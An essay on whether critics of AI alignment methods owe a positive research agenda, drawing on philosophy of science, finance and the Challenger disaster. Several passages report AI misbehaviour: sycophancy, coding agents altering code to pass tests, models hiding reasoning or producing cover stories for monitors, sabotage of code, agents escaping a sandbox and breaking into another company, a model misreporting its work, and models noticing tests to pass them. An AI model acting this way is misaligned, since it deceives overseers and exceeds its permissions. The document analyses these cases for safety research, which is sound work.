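# Whether critics of the current approach to AI alignment need a positive research agenda of their own

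## The present approach to AI alignment and the demand that critics offer a better one

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI described its aim as artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work) that is aligned with human values and follows human intent. Intent here includes both the instruction a user types and what the user takes for granted, such as that the answer will be true and harmless.

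Alignment failures are now common. In *AI in 2025*, Gleave (2025) described chatbots that reverse their answers to agree with what the user has just said. This fault is known as sycophancy, and he noted that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of one GPT-4 model because of it. He also described coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, that altered code to pass its tests without doing what it was meant to do.

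Some critics think that the methods developers use against such failures will stop working once AI systems become much more capable than people. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades. If humanity builds superintelligent AI with its current methods and understanding, he said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), "it would go catastrophically wrong". Such critics are often asked what they would do instead. Many have no research programme to offer, and the dispute is over whether, and how, this weakens their criticism.

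### What developers do now

The current approach to AI alignment combines several methods. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred its feedback-trained InstructGPT to an untuned model a hundred times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3's initial training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

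Human feedback helps only when the people giving it can tell good work from bad, which gets harder as the tasks get harder. Developers therefore also use AI systems to help judge the work. In an early OpenAI trial, people checking summaries found 50% more flaws on average when they could read a model's critiques. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also writes principles for its models in a document it calls a constitution. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that this works only because models learn concepts such as "harmless" from the human text developers first train them on.

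Testing is also part of the present approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares policies that provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Researchers also build "model organisms", models they deliberately try to make misaligned, to see how easily misalignment arises and to test remedies where they can measure success.

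After the tests, human reviewers and other AI models continue to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out before it acts, and checking the actions that follow. Developers also monitor the model's internal activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring consists of activation probes, which detect patterns in this activity. Such probes came out of interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained models. The chain of thought may be getting less useful for monitoring. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites insiders at both companies who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the monitors. These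 insiders are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can check their claim.

Developers increasingly hand parts of their safety work to AI systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environment. But these systems may not be trustworthy. Gleave cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on real coding environments learned to cheat on its tasks, then sabotaged code in a way that would make later cheating easier.

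The present approach depends on developers finding failures, repairing the method and carrying on. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then cut its frontier training off from the live internet and extended its monitoring. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The engineers already knew that case, so a new incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

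In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for itself and others. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case like those required in aviation and nuclear power, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

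People working on the current approach do not claim to have solved alignment. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", which is why it leans on containment during training. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought current models were fairly well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. His Anthropic colleague Jan Leike also thinks the hardest part is still to come. However, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who spoke to Transformer, left his safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough. Critics and practitioners therefore mostly agree that alignment is unsolved, but disagree about whether extending and repairing the present methods will solve it.

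### The exchange of December 2022

The demand for an alternative was especially plain after OpenAI published its 2022 plan. The plan had three parts: train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate AI, and train them to do alignment research. Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote it, said that nobody knew of a solution that would keep working however capable AI became. They proposed building a system aligned well enough to do alignment research faster and better than people can, and using it to look for such a solution. They warned that the plan could fail because OpenAI was under-investing in interpretability and in robustness (making systems behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions), because an AI assistant's subtle biases could spread through the evaluations it helped with, or because the least capable model that could help with alignment research might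 already be too dangerous to use.

MIRI responded on 1 December with *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, in which Rob Bensinger wrote up a point for two colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They strongly supported OpenAI for having a plan and publishing it, but disagreed with the plan itself, which they summarised as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, since Yudkowsky's impression was that neither had one. They argued that people writing a plan have to state their project's crucial assumptions in one place, where others can spot inconsistencies and the plan can be revised as new information arrives.

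The second challenge was for readers. Yudkowsky and Soares were considering publishing their views on OpenAI's plan, and they wanted readers to write down their own first, thoroughly enough that MIRI would have nothing to add. They asked for criticism of the plan but not for an alternative to it.

Critics responded, and a member of the OpenAI team thanked them and asked for more. One reader listed several objections, writing that OpenAI was assuming that failures would come with clear warning, that it could hold back new capabilities while alignment work caught up, and that AI assistants would speed up alignment research more than they sped up everything else. The reader added that OpenAI had named no way of noticing if any of these assumptions proved false. Developers, like critics, can also be accused of lacking a positive proposal. The same reader complained that OpenAI had published only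 a "meta-plan", since it proposed to build something that would then work out how to solve alignment.

Another commenter then asked what MIRI's own current plan was, recalling that the institute had moved away from an earlier research agenda. A MIRI staff member replied that a plan for alignment and deployment was crucial for organisations trying to build AGI, but that MIRI was not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Because MIRI did want to make progress on alignment, the staff member also answered the narrower question of what its plan was for solving the problem, saying "we don't currently have one."

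The rest of the reply described what MIRI did without a plan. It had committed fully to a set of research directions from 2017 and concluded in late 2020 that they were progressing too slowly. Since then it had looked for funding for any idea with even "a tiny scrap of hope". It would put all its resources behind an idea that showed significant hope, but it knew of none. The staff member advised developers to aim for a "pivotal act", an action carried out with an AI system that would end the period of acute danger while requiring the system to be aligned as little as possible. A reader objected that a pivotal act would take a great deal of good judgement, and that researchers who advance AI capabilities had generally shown poor judgement by doing so.

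The answer about MIRI's plan did not satisfy everyone either. One commenter argued that MIRI wanted to build a safe AGI itself, so what it would do if it thought it could build one was surely relevant. Another replied that a very small group not actively trying to build one did not need a plan "in the same sense".

Bensinger's stated reason for wanting plans gives some support to this division between builders and critics. If a plan is meant to expose the assumptions a project is about to act on, the people about to act should be the first to provide one. But MIRI was also acting, on a smaller scale, by directing money and researchers' time according to its own view of which ideas were promising, and a sceptic could fairly ask to see the assumptions behind those choices. The exchange also left unclear what the critics were claiming and what would have counted as an alternative.

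### Four claims and three kinds of alternative

A critic of an alignment method may be claiming only that the argument for it has a gap. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raises an objection of this sort to OpenAI's assumption that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, so that people could check work they could not have done themselves. It grants that the assumption might be true, but says that evaluating alignment research is currently difficult. If that is right, OpenAI has not shown that its plan will work, although it still might.

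It is a stronger claim that the method will fail at some level of capability. A commenter on Bensinger's post argued for this with a little probability theory. Developers select models by their behaviour. A sufficiently intelligent model that knows it is under selection will behave well if it has good values, and will also behave well if it has bad ones and wants to get through training. Call good behaviour $B$. Then

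$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid B)}{P(\text{unaligned}\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid \text{aligned})}{P(B\mid \text{unaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{unaligned})}$$

and if both kinds of model behave equally well, the first fraction on the right is about one. Developers who observe good behaviour then learn nothing about which kind of model they have, and are left with the odds they started from. The commenter thought those odds very poor, because most possible intelligent systems would not share human values. Both steps are open to dispute (training on human text may improve the starting odds a good deal), but a critic who argues like this is predicting a failure, which goes well beyond finding a hole in someone's reasoning.

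Other criticisms are about what people should do. A critic may say that researchers should move their effort elsewhere. MIRI concluded something similar about its own work in 2024, when it said policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. Or a critic may say that nobody should build systems on the present basis. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills take that position and want their companies to stop training new models. Their colleagues also accept that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, but some of them believe the problem is fixable.

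That split among people who share a premise is a reason to keep the four claims separate. Similarly, in the 2022 thread, one critic who rejected the assumptions behind OpenAI's plan still agreed that researchers should use AI assistants for alignment research if the only alternative was not using them. The critic would have preferred doing nothing only if the work also advanced AI capabilities and OpenAI could not keep the results to itself.

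The phrase "positive agenda" is just as loose. It can mean a research programme that its proponents hope will solve the problem. MIRI once had such a programme, Agent Foundations, which was an attempt to work out the basic theory of how a reasoning agent makes decisions in a world it is part of.

It can also mean a test that any solution must pass. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) sets such a test. He wants justified reason to believe that an AGI powerful enough to be pivotally useful "will not kill literally everyone", and he says he does not care what method achieves this. A developer can use such a test to reject a proposal, but not to learn how to make a better one.

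An alternative can also mean a course of action, such as the halt to the development of more capable systems that MIRI later came to advocate. A halt would change what developers do without giving them new alignment methods. When the MIRI staff member said in December 2022 that the institute had no plan, it lacked a research programme that its leaders believed in. It did have a policy for spending its money and some advice for developers, and Yudkowsky had already published his test.

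There are roughly three views on what critics owe. On the comparative view, researchers can reject a theory or method only in favour of a rival, so a critic has to supply or point to one. On the stand-alone view, whether a criticism is sound does not depend on what else the critic can offer. On the claim-relative view, what critics owe depends on what they assert or recommend.

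## The case for requiring an alternative

The comparative view comes from the philosophy of science, and it spread mainly through Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that scientists in an established field work within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and model solutions that guides what they study and how. In his account, they never abandon a paradigm just because it clashes with observation. "The decision to reject one paradigm is always simultaneously the decision to accept another," he wrote, and scientists reach it by comparing both paradigms with nature and with each other. Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, called this the received view, though he thought it was false.

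Kuhn meant the rule partly as a description of history and partly as a claim about what research is. In *The Response to Crisis*, a chapter of the same book, he argued that once a field has found its first paradigm, nobody can do research in it without one. He concluded that a scientist who rejects a paradigm without replacing it has given up science, and that this reflects on the scientist rather than on the paradigm. A critic of alignment methods who has no research programme is open to the same charge.

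The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Kuhn had made scientific change look like a mystical conversion, and he wanted a rule that would make it rational. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, separated refuting a theory from rejecting it. A well-tested result refutes a theory by contradicting it, and this happens to all theories, usually from the start. But for rejection, he wrote, "There must be no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory." A better theory rules out more than its rival does, and experiments have confirmed some of its extra predictions. For example, Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses counted against Descartes's theory that vortices carry them, but in Lakatos's account scientists dropped the vortices only because of Newton. Two years later Lakatos went further and would not even call a theory "falsified"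 until a better one had appeared.

Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) extends the idea to every judgement of a theory, favourable or unfavourable. His principle is that a theory should be judged by how effective it is compared with its competitors, whatever its absolute merits. Kline found no explicit argument for this principle in the book, and took that as a sign of how readily philosophers had come to accept it.

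### The argument from failed predictions

The argument for the rule starts from the claim that every theory has problems. In 1965 Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, made this claim about every interesting theory. Kuhn argued that if any failure to fit the facts justified rejecting a theory, scientists ought to reject all theories at all times. They therefore need a way to tell a fatal failure from one that further work will resolve.

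Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, had explained early in the twentieth century why this is hard. A theory $T$ rarely predicts an observation $O$ by itself. Scientists derive $O$ from $T$ together with auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ about their instruments, the starting conditions and other theories. If they then fail to observe $O$, all that follows is

$$\neg T \lor \neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_n$$

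which means that at least one of the premises is false. As Brown (2017), in *Philosophy of Science circa 1950–2000*, points out, the scientists learn nothing from this about how many premises are wrong, or which.

Brown's example is an experiment that Raymond Davis proposed to test the accepted theory of how stars produce energy, by measuring the rate at which neutrinos, particles that are very hard to detect, arrive from the sun. From the first run, the count was much lower than the theory predicted. Physicists built new detectors and worked on the discrepancy for about thirty years. In the late 1990s they concluded that the theory of the sun had been right. The error was in the theory of neutrinos, which Davis had assumed when he designed the instrument. Astronomers who treated the early results as disproving the theory of the sun would have given up a sound theory.

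Scientists can defend a theory this way for a long time. Lakatos used to tell his students about an imaginary planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian suggests that an unseen planet is pulling it off course, and astronomers build a bigger telescope to look for it. They find nothing, so the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the second planet, and they send a satellite to look for the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, the Newtonian questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Lakatos thought this could be excellent science, as long as each change led to a new prediction and some of those predictions came true. He called such a series of changes progressive, and a series that only explains away the latest failure degenerating.

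Feyerabend observed that a discrepancy might always come from a faulty calculation or a bad observation, so it is often better to wait before blaming the theory. On his account, an alternative changes this if it explains the discrepancy, works wherever the old theory worked, succeeds in new areas, and has some further advantage such as simplicity. Scientists then have a reason to blame the old theory, because the new one has solved a puzzle that the old one had not, and they also have a theory to replace it with. Feyerabend was more cautious than Kuhn and did not claim that an alternative was always necessary.

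Some history also supports the argument. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine did not fit, since careful measurement gave it a weight of 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving purification methods. The chemist Jean Stas gave up and declared the idea unfounded in 1860. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school found that two forms of an element can behave identically in every chemical reaction but differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two such forms, each with a weight close to a whole number. Chemists had wrongly assumed that they could separate any two pure elements by chemical means. Lakatos concluded that there had never been any reason to eliminate Prout's programme.

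But Stas was right that the chlorine he or any other chemist could obtain had an atomic weight of 35.5, and anyone who needed to weigh some out would have done well to believe him over Prout. He had no better theory of atomic weights and did not need one to make his measurement. Lakatos also accepted that setbacks lead most individual scientists to shelve a programme and join another. His rule is about what a whole field should keep open, so it cannot show that Stas had to offer a theory before he left Prout's programme.

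### Fama's rule in economics

Economists have argued over a similar requirement. Under the efficient market hypothesis, share prices fully reflect the available information. By the late 1990s, many studies had found that share prices seemed to react too much or too little to events and take years to correct. In *Market efficiency, long-term returns, and behavioral finance*, Fama (1998) complained that these studies rarely tested a specific alternative to market efficiency. Their alternative was just "market inefficiency", which he considered unacceptably vague. He granted that market efficiency, like every model, is a faulty description of how prices form, but he held that economists could replace it only with a better specific model that further tests might reject.

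Fama wanted the alternative spelled out because a researcher who is free to call either overreaction or underreaction "inefficiency" can count every anomaly as support. Even if markets are efficient, chance will produce some apparent anomalies, and these should split about evenly between overreaction and underreaction. He found roughly that split in the published studies. A specific model, by contrast, has to predict when investors will overreact and when they will underreact. Researchers had recently proposed two models of investors' biases to make such predictions. Fama found that they worked well on the anomalies they were designed to explain and badly on several others.

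Duhem's problem is severe in this field because researchers can call a return abnormal only if they have a model of normal returns, so each test of market efficiency also tests that model. Loughran and Ritter found in 1995 that investing a dollar in every new share issue would have left someone, after five years, with about 70% as much as investing the same money in companies of similar size. When Brav and Gompers compared companies' first share issues with firms similar in both size and the ratio of book value to market price, the gap disappeared. Defenders of efficiency can also appeal to risk. According to Chicago Booth's *fair game*, they explain the higher returns on "value" shares, those with low prices relative to measures such as earnings, as compensation for taking more risk.

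In practice Fama was less strict than his rule, and he left market efficiency open to criticism even though its supporters could always defend it by blaming something else. He asked whether the anomalies were so overwhelming that efficiency was no longer a viable working model, even without an alternative. He said no, based on the quality of the evidence. Researchers had an incentive to look for striking anomalies, rational pricing of risk could explain some of them, and most became marginal or disappeared when measured in another reasonable way. He also admitted that an even split between overreaction and underreaction would be little comfort if the anomalies were too large to attribute to chance. This suggests that large and stable anomalies could have changed his answer without a rival model.

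His paper also shows that Duhem's problem is worse in some tests than in others. Over the few days after an announcement, the expected return is close to zero on any reasonable model, so the choice of model hardly affects the result. Over longer periods it matters much more. Suppose the model is wrong by $x$ per month and the monthly returns vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $N$ months the error has added up to $Nx$, while the standard error of the total has grown only to $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. The ratio between them is

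$$\frac{Nx}{\sigma\sqrt{N}}=\frac{x\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

which keeps rising with $N$, so an effect that comes entirely from the faulty model will eventually look statistically reliable. Researchers who know this can choose tests that depend very little on the auxiliary assumption. If a theory fails a test of that kind, they have a much better reason to blame the theory.

### The practical version for alignment

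The same ambiguity arises when an AI system misbehaves. After OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026, an observer could have blamed the training meant to make them follow instructions, the tasks that rewarded them for getting around obstacles, or a flaw in the sandbox. A critic who cites the escape as proof that feedback training does not work has to show why the other explanations are less likely.

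The comparative view also has a practical argument behind it, because developers rely on their methods every day. A developer that drops a weak method without replacing it and keeps building is less protected than before. Every method also looks bad when judged alone. Feedback training has produced sycophantic chatbots, and some models reportedly fool their monitors. But if OpenAI had scrapped monitoring for that reason, it would have had no early warning of the September 2026 incident.

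People in the field reason this way. The critic in the 2022 thread preferred AI assistants to nothing, and Leike and his co-authors recommended their plan while warning that it could fail.

The practical argument assumes that the developer will build and run the same systems with or without the method. But a weak method can make people confident enough to build something they would otherwise have left alone, and in that case dropping the method might make everyone safer. The critic in the 2022 thread allowed for something like this by making an exception for work that would also spread new AI capabilities.

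### Kline's objection

Kline could hardly find a sustained defence of the comparative view, so he had to reconstruct the argument for it himself. He granted that every theory faces anomalies and that Duhem was right about failed predictions. In his view, this shows only that no experiment can conclusively falsify a theory. The comparative view follows only if rejecting a theory on the evidence alone requires conclusive falsification, and according to Kline, neither Kuhn nor anyone else had argued for that premise. If the auxiliary assumptions are extremely probable, a failed prediction can be good enough reason to reject the theory.

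A little probability theory makes his point exact. Write $A$ for all the auxiliary assumptions together. If $T$ and $A$ jointly imply $O$, and scientists find that $O$ is false, then $T$ can be true only if $A$ is false. So

$$P(T\mid \neg O)\le P(\neg A\mid \neg O)$$

and someone who is still 95% sure of the auxiliary assumptions after the experiment can give the theory a probability of at most 5%. This holds whether or not a rival exists. A defender can still ask how anyone could remain 95% sure of $A$ after such a surprise, and that is a question about statistics as much as philosophy.

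Laudan had come close to conceding Kline's point in 1965, when he defended Duhem against the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum. Grünbaum had described a case where he thought scientists could establish the auxiliary assumptions and so falsify a geometrical hypothesis. Laudan replied that the crucial assumption was probable but not known to be true, so scientists were not forced to give up the hypothesis. He admitted that the experiment might lead a rational person to stop putting the hypothesis forward, but said that prudence carries no logical weight. Prudence is enough for a critic of alignment methods, because nobody debating those methods needs logical proof that one will fail before deciding that it would be unwise to depend on it.

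Kline suspected that Kuhn had confused rejecting a theory with ceasing to use it. Physicists have long believed that classical mechanics is false, but they still use it more often than the theories that replaced it. Developers can likewise believe that feedback training will fail on systems much more capable than people and still use it on today's chatbots, where it helps. The practical argument is a good answer to a critic who wants developers to drop the method now and keep building without it, but not to one who predicts that the method will eventually fail. That prediction may be true even if developers have nothing better to use.

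### Theories that scientists rejected without a replacement

Kuhn had also appealed to history, and Kline answered with counterexamples. The most detailed concerns the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, now called Fraunhofer lines. John Herschel and David Brewster thought that gases in the sun's atmosphere absorbed the missing light. In 1835 James Forbes, a physicist in Edinburgh, devised a test. Light from the edge of the sun's disc passes through more of its atmosphere than light from the middle, so if they were right, it should show more and broader lines. Forbes looked during an eclipse in 1836, saw no difference, and concluded that the absorption theory was wrong. Brewster repeated the work and agreed, adding that nobody had a satisfactory account of the lines. There was none until Gustav Kirchhoff's work of 1859.

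Another case is Isaac Newton's work with prisms. Under the accepted laws of refraction, light passing through a prism should have formed a circular image, but Newton found that the image was oblong. He considered assumptions that might rescue the laws, and showed that better measurements would not bring their prediction any closer to the result. James Clerk Maxwell did something similar with the kinetic theory of gases, which explains heat as the motion of molecules. The theory gave wrong values for the specific heats of some gases (how much heat they take up as they warm). Maxwell tried giving the molecules increasingly complicated internal structures, and then tried to prove that no structure the theory allowed could work. He decided that the theory was mistaken and beyond repair, and was discouraged because he had no idea what would turn out to be right.

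These cases count heavily against the claim that scientists never reject a theory without accepting another, but they are less encouraging as examples of good judgement. Kirchhoff's successful explanation was that vapours in the sun's atmosphere absorb the light, so Herschel and Brewster had been broadly right. The fault must have been in Forbes's assumptions about that atmosphere or in the limits of his instrument. Physicists never abandoned the kinetic theory, and quantum theory later accounted for the specific heats. According to Lakatos, Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, eventually decided the contest in favour of the atomists. Newton was right to reject the old laws, but he had an alternative. He announced in 1672, along with the prism experiment, that white light is a mixture of rays that bend by different amounts.

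A defender of the comparative view can fairly say that Forbes and Maxwell made exactly the mistake Duhem's argument would lead us to expect. But three cases are too few to show how often this happens. Kline also replied that rejection need not be permanent, and Kuhn himself allowed that scientists might return to a theory they had rejected. Forbes had derived a clear prediction, and both he and his opponent had checked it, so it was reasonable in 1840 to disbelieve the absorption theory, although it would have been foolish to forbid anyone to work on it.

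### Whether an alignment method is more like a hypothesis or a paradigm

The defender's other reply is that the comparative view was only ever about large frameworks. Kline accepted that the view is plainly false of single hypotheses, which scientists discard all the time without replacing them, and that a sympathetic reader of Kuhn would limit it to something larger. When physicists gave up the absorption theory, they still had the rest of optics to work with, but losing a paradigm would have left them with no agreed way to do research. Kline replied that Kuhn had meant the view as a criticism of earlier philosophers, who wrote about theories and had no notion of a paradigm. If it applies only to paradigms, it no longer contradicts those philosophers.

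The current approach to alignment as a whole looks more like a paradigm, or what Lakatos called a research programme. Such a programme has a hard core, which its supporters agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when something goes wrong. The core here might be the belief that people can keep AI systems under control by training them on feedback, watching for failures and repairing the method as they go. The particular tests, monitors and training environments belong to the belt. After the escape in July 2026, OpenAI changed its containment and monitoring but kept the core belief.

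Critics and developers can argue about whether a change is progressive or degenerating, in Lakatos's sense, without having a rival programme. It is a poor sign if a repair would have caught only the incident that prompted it, and a better sign if it also catches new failures. OpenAI's extended monitoring did well by that test in September, although we can learn little from one incident about a system much more capable than the people watching it.

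Many of the claims that support the current approach are much smaller than this. Two examples are that people can check alignment research more easily than they can produce it, and that a model which behaves well in training has the values its developers wanted. Forbes tested hypotheses of this kind, and a critic can give good reasons to reject either one without having an alternative.

The claim that a particular system is safe enough to build is also a hypothesis. Lakatos wanted to protect research programmes because scientists who give up too early may lose something valuable, as chemists would have done if they had all followed Stas. That is a good reason to let people keep working on feedback training and monitoring while the methods have serious faults. It is a much weaker reason to rely on those methods when deciding to build a more capable system, because a mistake there could do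 more than waste the researchers' own time, which was most of what Prout's followers risked by purifying chlorine for decades.

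## The case that a criticism needs no alternative

On the stand-alone view, whether a criticism is sound does not depend on whether the critic can offer an alternative. The clearest examples come from mathematics. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood drew a map on which one of its steps failed. Heawood could not repair the step, and he described the aims of his paper as "rather destructive than constructive". Kempe admitted the mistake and could not repair it either. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, with the help of a computer.

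For most of a century, then, nobody had a proof. It would still have been absurd to keep using Kempe's for lack of a better one, and the gap would have been the same if a student had found it. Heawood was right that the proof failed, but this didn't settle whether the theorem was true or whether Kempe's approach was worth pursuing. The theorem was true, and Appel and Haken built on Kempe's approach to prove it.

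### Defeaters

Outside mathematics, people mostly argue from evidence that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. The philosopher John Pollock called a reason that takes away such support a defeater, and in *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987) he described two kinds. Suppose someone concludes that an object is red because it looks red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as the word of the person who painted the object white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, such as the discovery that red lamps light the room. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

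In September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when its tests produced a rebutting defeater, in this case evidence against the claim that the model was aligned enough to ship. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the results. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. The researchers who raised the concern did not need a better training method for their concern to be valid. OpenAI could keep offering the previous model, which made it easier to act on the results but did not affect whether they were correct.

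Criticisms that undercut the evidence for a model's alignment often concern the tests themselves. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. OpenAI now wants developers to track how often this happens and to set levels at which it would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Some invented numbers show how much damage this can do. Suppose that an aligned model passes a safety test 95% of the time, and that a misaligned model passes 10% of the time when it does not notice the test. A pass then favours alignment by 9.5 to 1. Now suppose that a misaligned model notices the test with probability $r$, and always passes when it does. The ratio becomes

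$$\frac{0.95}{r+0.1(1-r)}$$

which is about 1.7 if $r$ is one half, and slightly below 1 if the model always notices. A critic with good evidence that $r$ is high has destroyed most of the value of the test, and need not know of a better test or even believe that the model is misaligned.

The commenter who used probability theory to criticize OpenAI's plan in 2022 combined both kinds of defeater. The claim that aligned and misaligned models would behave equally well in training is an undercutting defeater for the evidence of good behaviour. The claim that most possible intelligent systems would not share human values is an attempted rebutting defeater. A reader who rejects the second claim still has to answer the first.

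A developer could reply that undercutting is too easy. No set of tests covers every situation, so a critic can always say that the next model might behave differently. If that objection were enough, no evidence of safety would ever count. Requiring an alternative would at least make the critic propose something that could turn out to be wrong.

But someone who says the lamps might be red, without having looked at them, has not given a reason to doubt the colour of the object. Pollock's defeaters have to be reasons, not bare possibilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains an example of a real defeater. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Anyone relying on those evaluations for a similar model then had a specific reason to worry. OpenAI paused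 access and built new evaluations, but the old ones would have been just as inadequate if it had not known how to replace them. Asking critics for evidence behind their doubts is fairer than asking them for an alternative, and it deals with the same abuse.

### The burden of proof

Most critics of alignment methods have not refuted them, so a lot depends on who has the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. One view is that whoever wants to build something dangerous has to show that it is safe, and the critic only has to show that they have not done so. The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known case in which people reversed this rule.

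On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA about the launch planned for the next morning. Forecasters expected an unusually cold night. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rings too stiff to seal in time. On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, hot gas had leaked past some of these seals. Thiokol recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

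NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme, pointed out that gas had also leaked on a much warmer flight, so the data did not settle whether temperature mattered. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves, and one of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They returned to the call and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

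Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. He said this was the reverse of the usual position in a flight review. Lund similarly said that he and his colleagues had tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work.

The engineers had better evidence than they managed to present. They had concentrated on the flights with damaged seals, but the flights without damage matter just as much. By the commission's count, seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

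$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}}=\frac{35}{10626}\approx 0.3\%$$

This makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. Still, anyone who had to show that night that the joints were safe in the cold would have failed, because no shuttle had ever launched at such a low temperature.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan was more sympathetic to NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA's culture demanded hard data for any engineering recommendation, and that Thiokol's presentation was weak by the standards its own engineers normally accepted. That helps to explain why honest managers rejected the warning, but it does not show that they should have treated an untested temperature as safe. The engineers did have an alternative in one sense, because they could recommend waiting for warmer weather,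 which was sensible even without a redesigned joint.

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the people who wanted to go ahead with testing seem not to have had to show that it was safe, as with Challenger. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The Times saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous, and a company spokesman said OpenAI takes such concerns seriously.

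### How a safety case works

Some industries formally require builders to show that their systems are safe. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore platforms to submit a safety case to a regulator, which is a written argument that the platform is safe enough to operate. The regulator can reject this argument without designing a better platform.

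The writer of a safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For an AI training run, the main claim might be that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. A developer could support it by arguing that the model will probably not try to escape, that the sandbox will hold if it does, and that monitors will alert someone in time if the sandbox fails. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the developer also has to show that the claims do not all depend on the same assumption, because a model able to defeat the sandbox may be able to fool the monitors too.

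In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed adapting Pollock's defeaters to build such arguments out of doubts. One of their examples is the claim that a light will come on when someone flips a switch. It will not if the bulb is defective, there is no power, or the switch isn't connected to the lamp. Each of these possibilities is a rebutting defeater, and the engineer looks for evidence that eliminates it. Someone might shake the bulb, hear no rattle, and conclude that the filament is intact. But that person might be hard of hearing. *Eliminative Argumentation* calls this kind of doubt about the evidence an undermining defeater.

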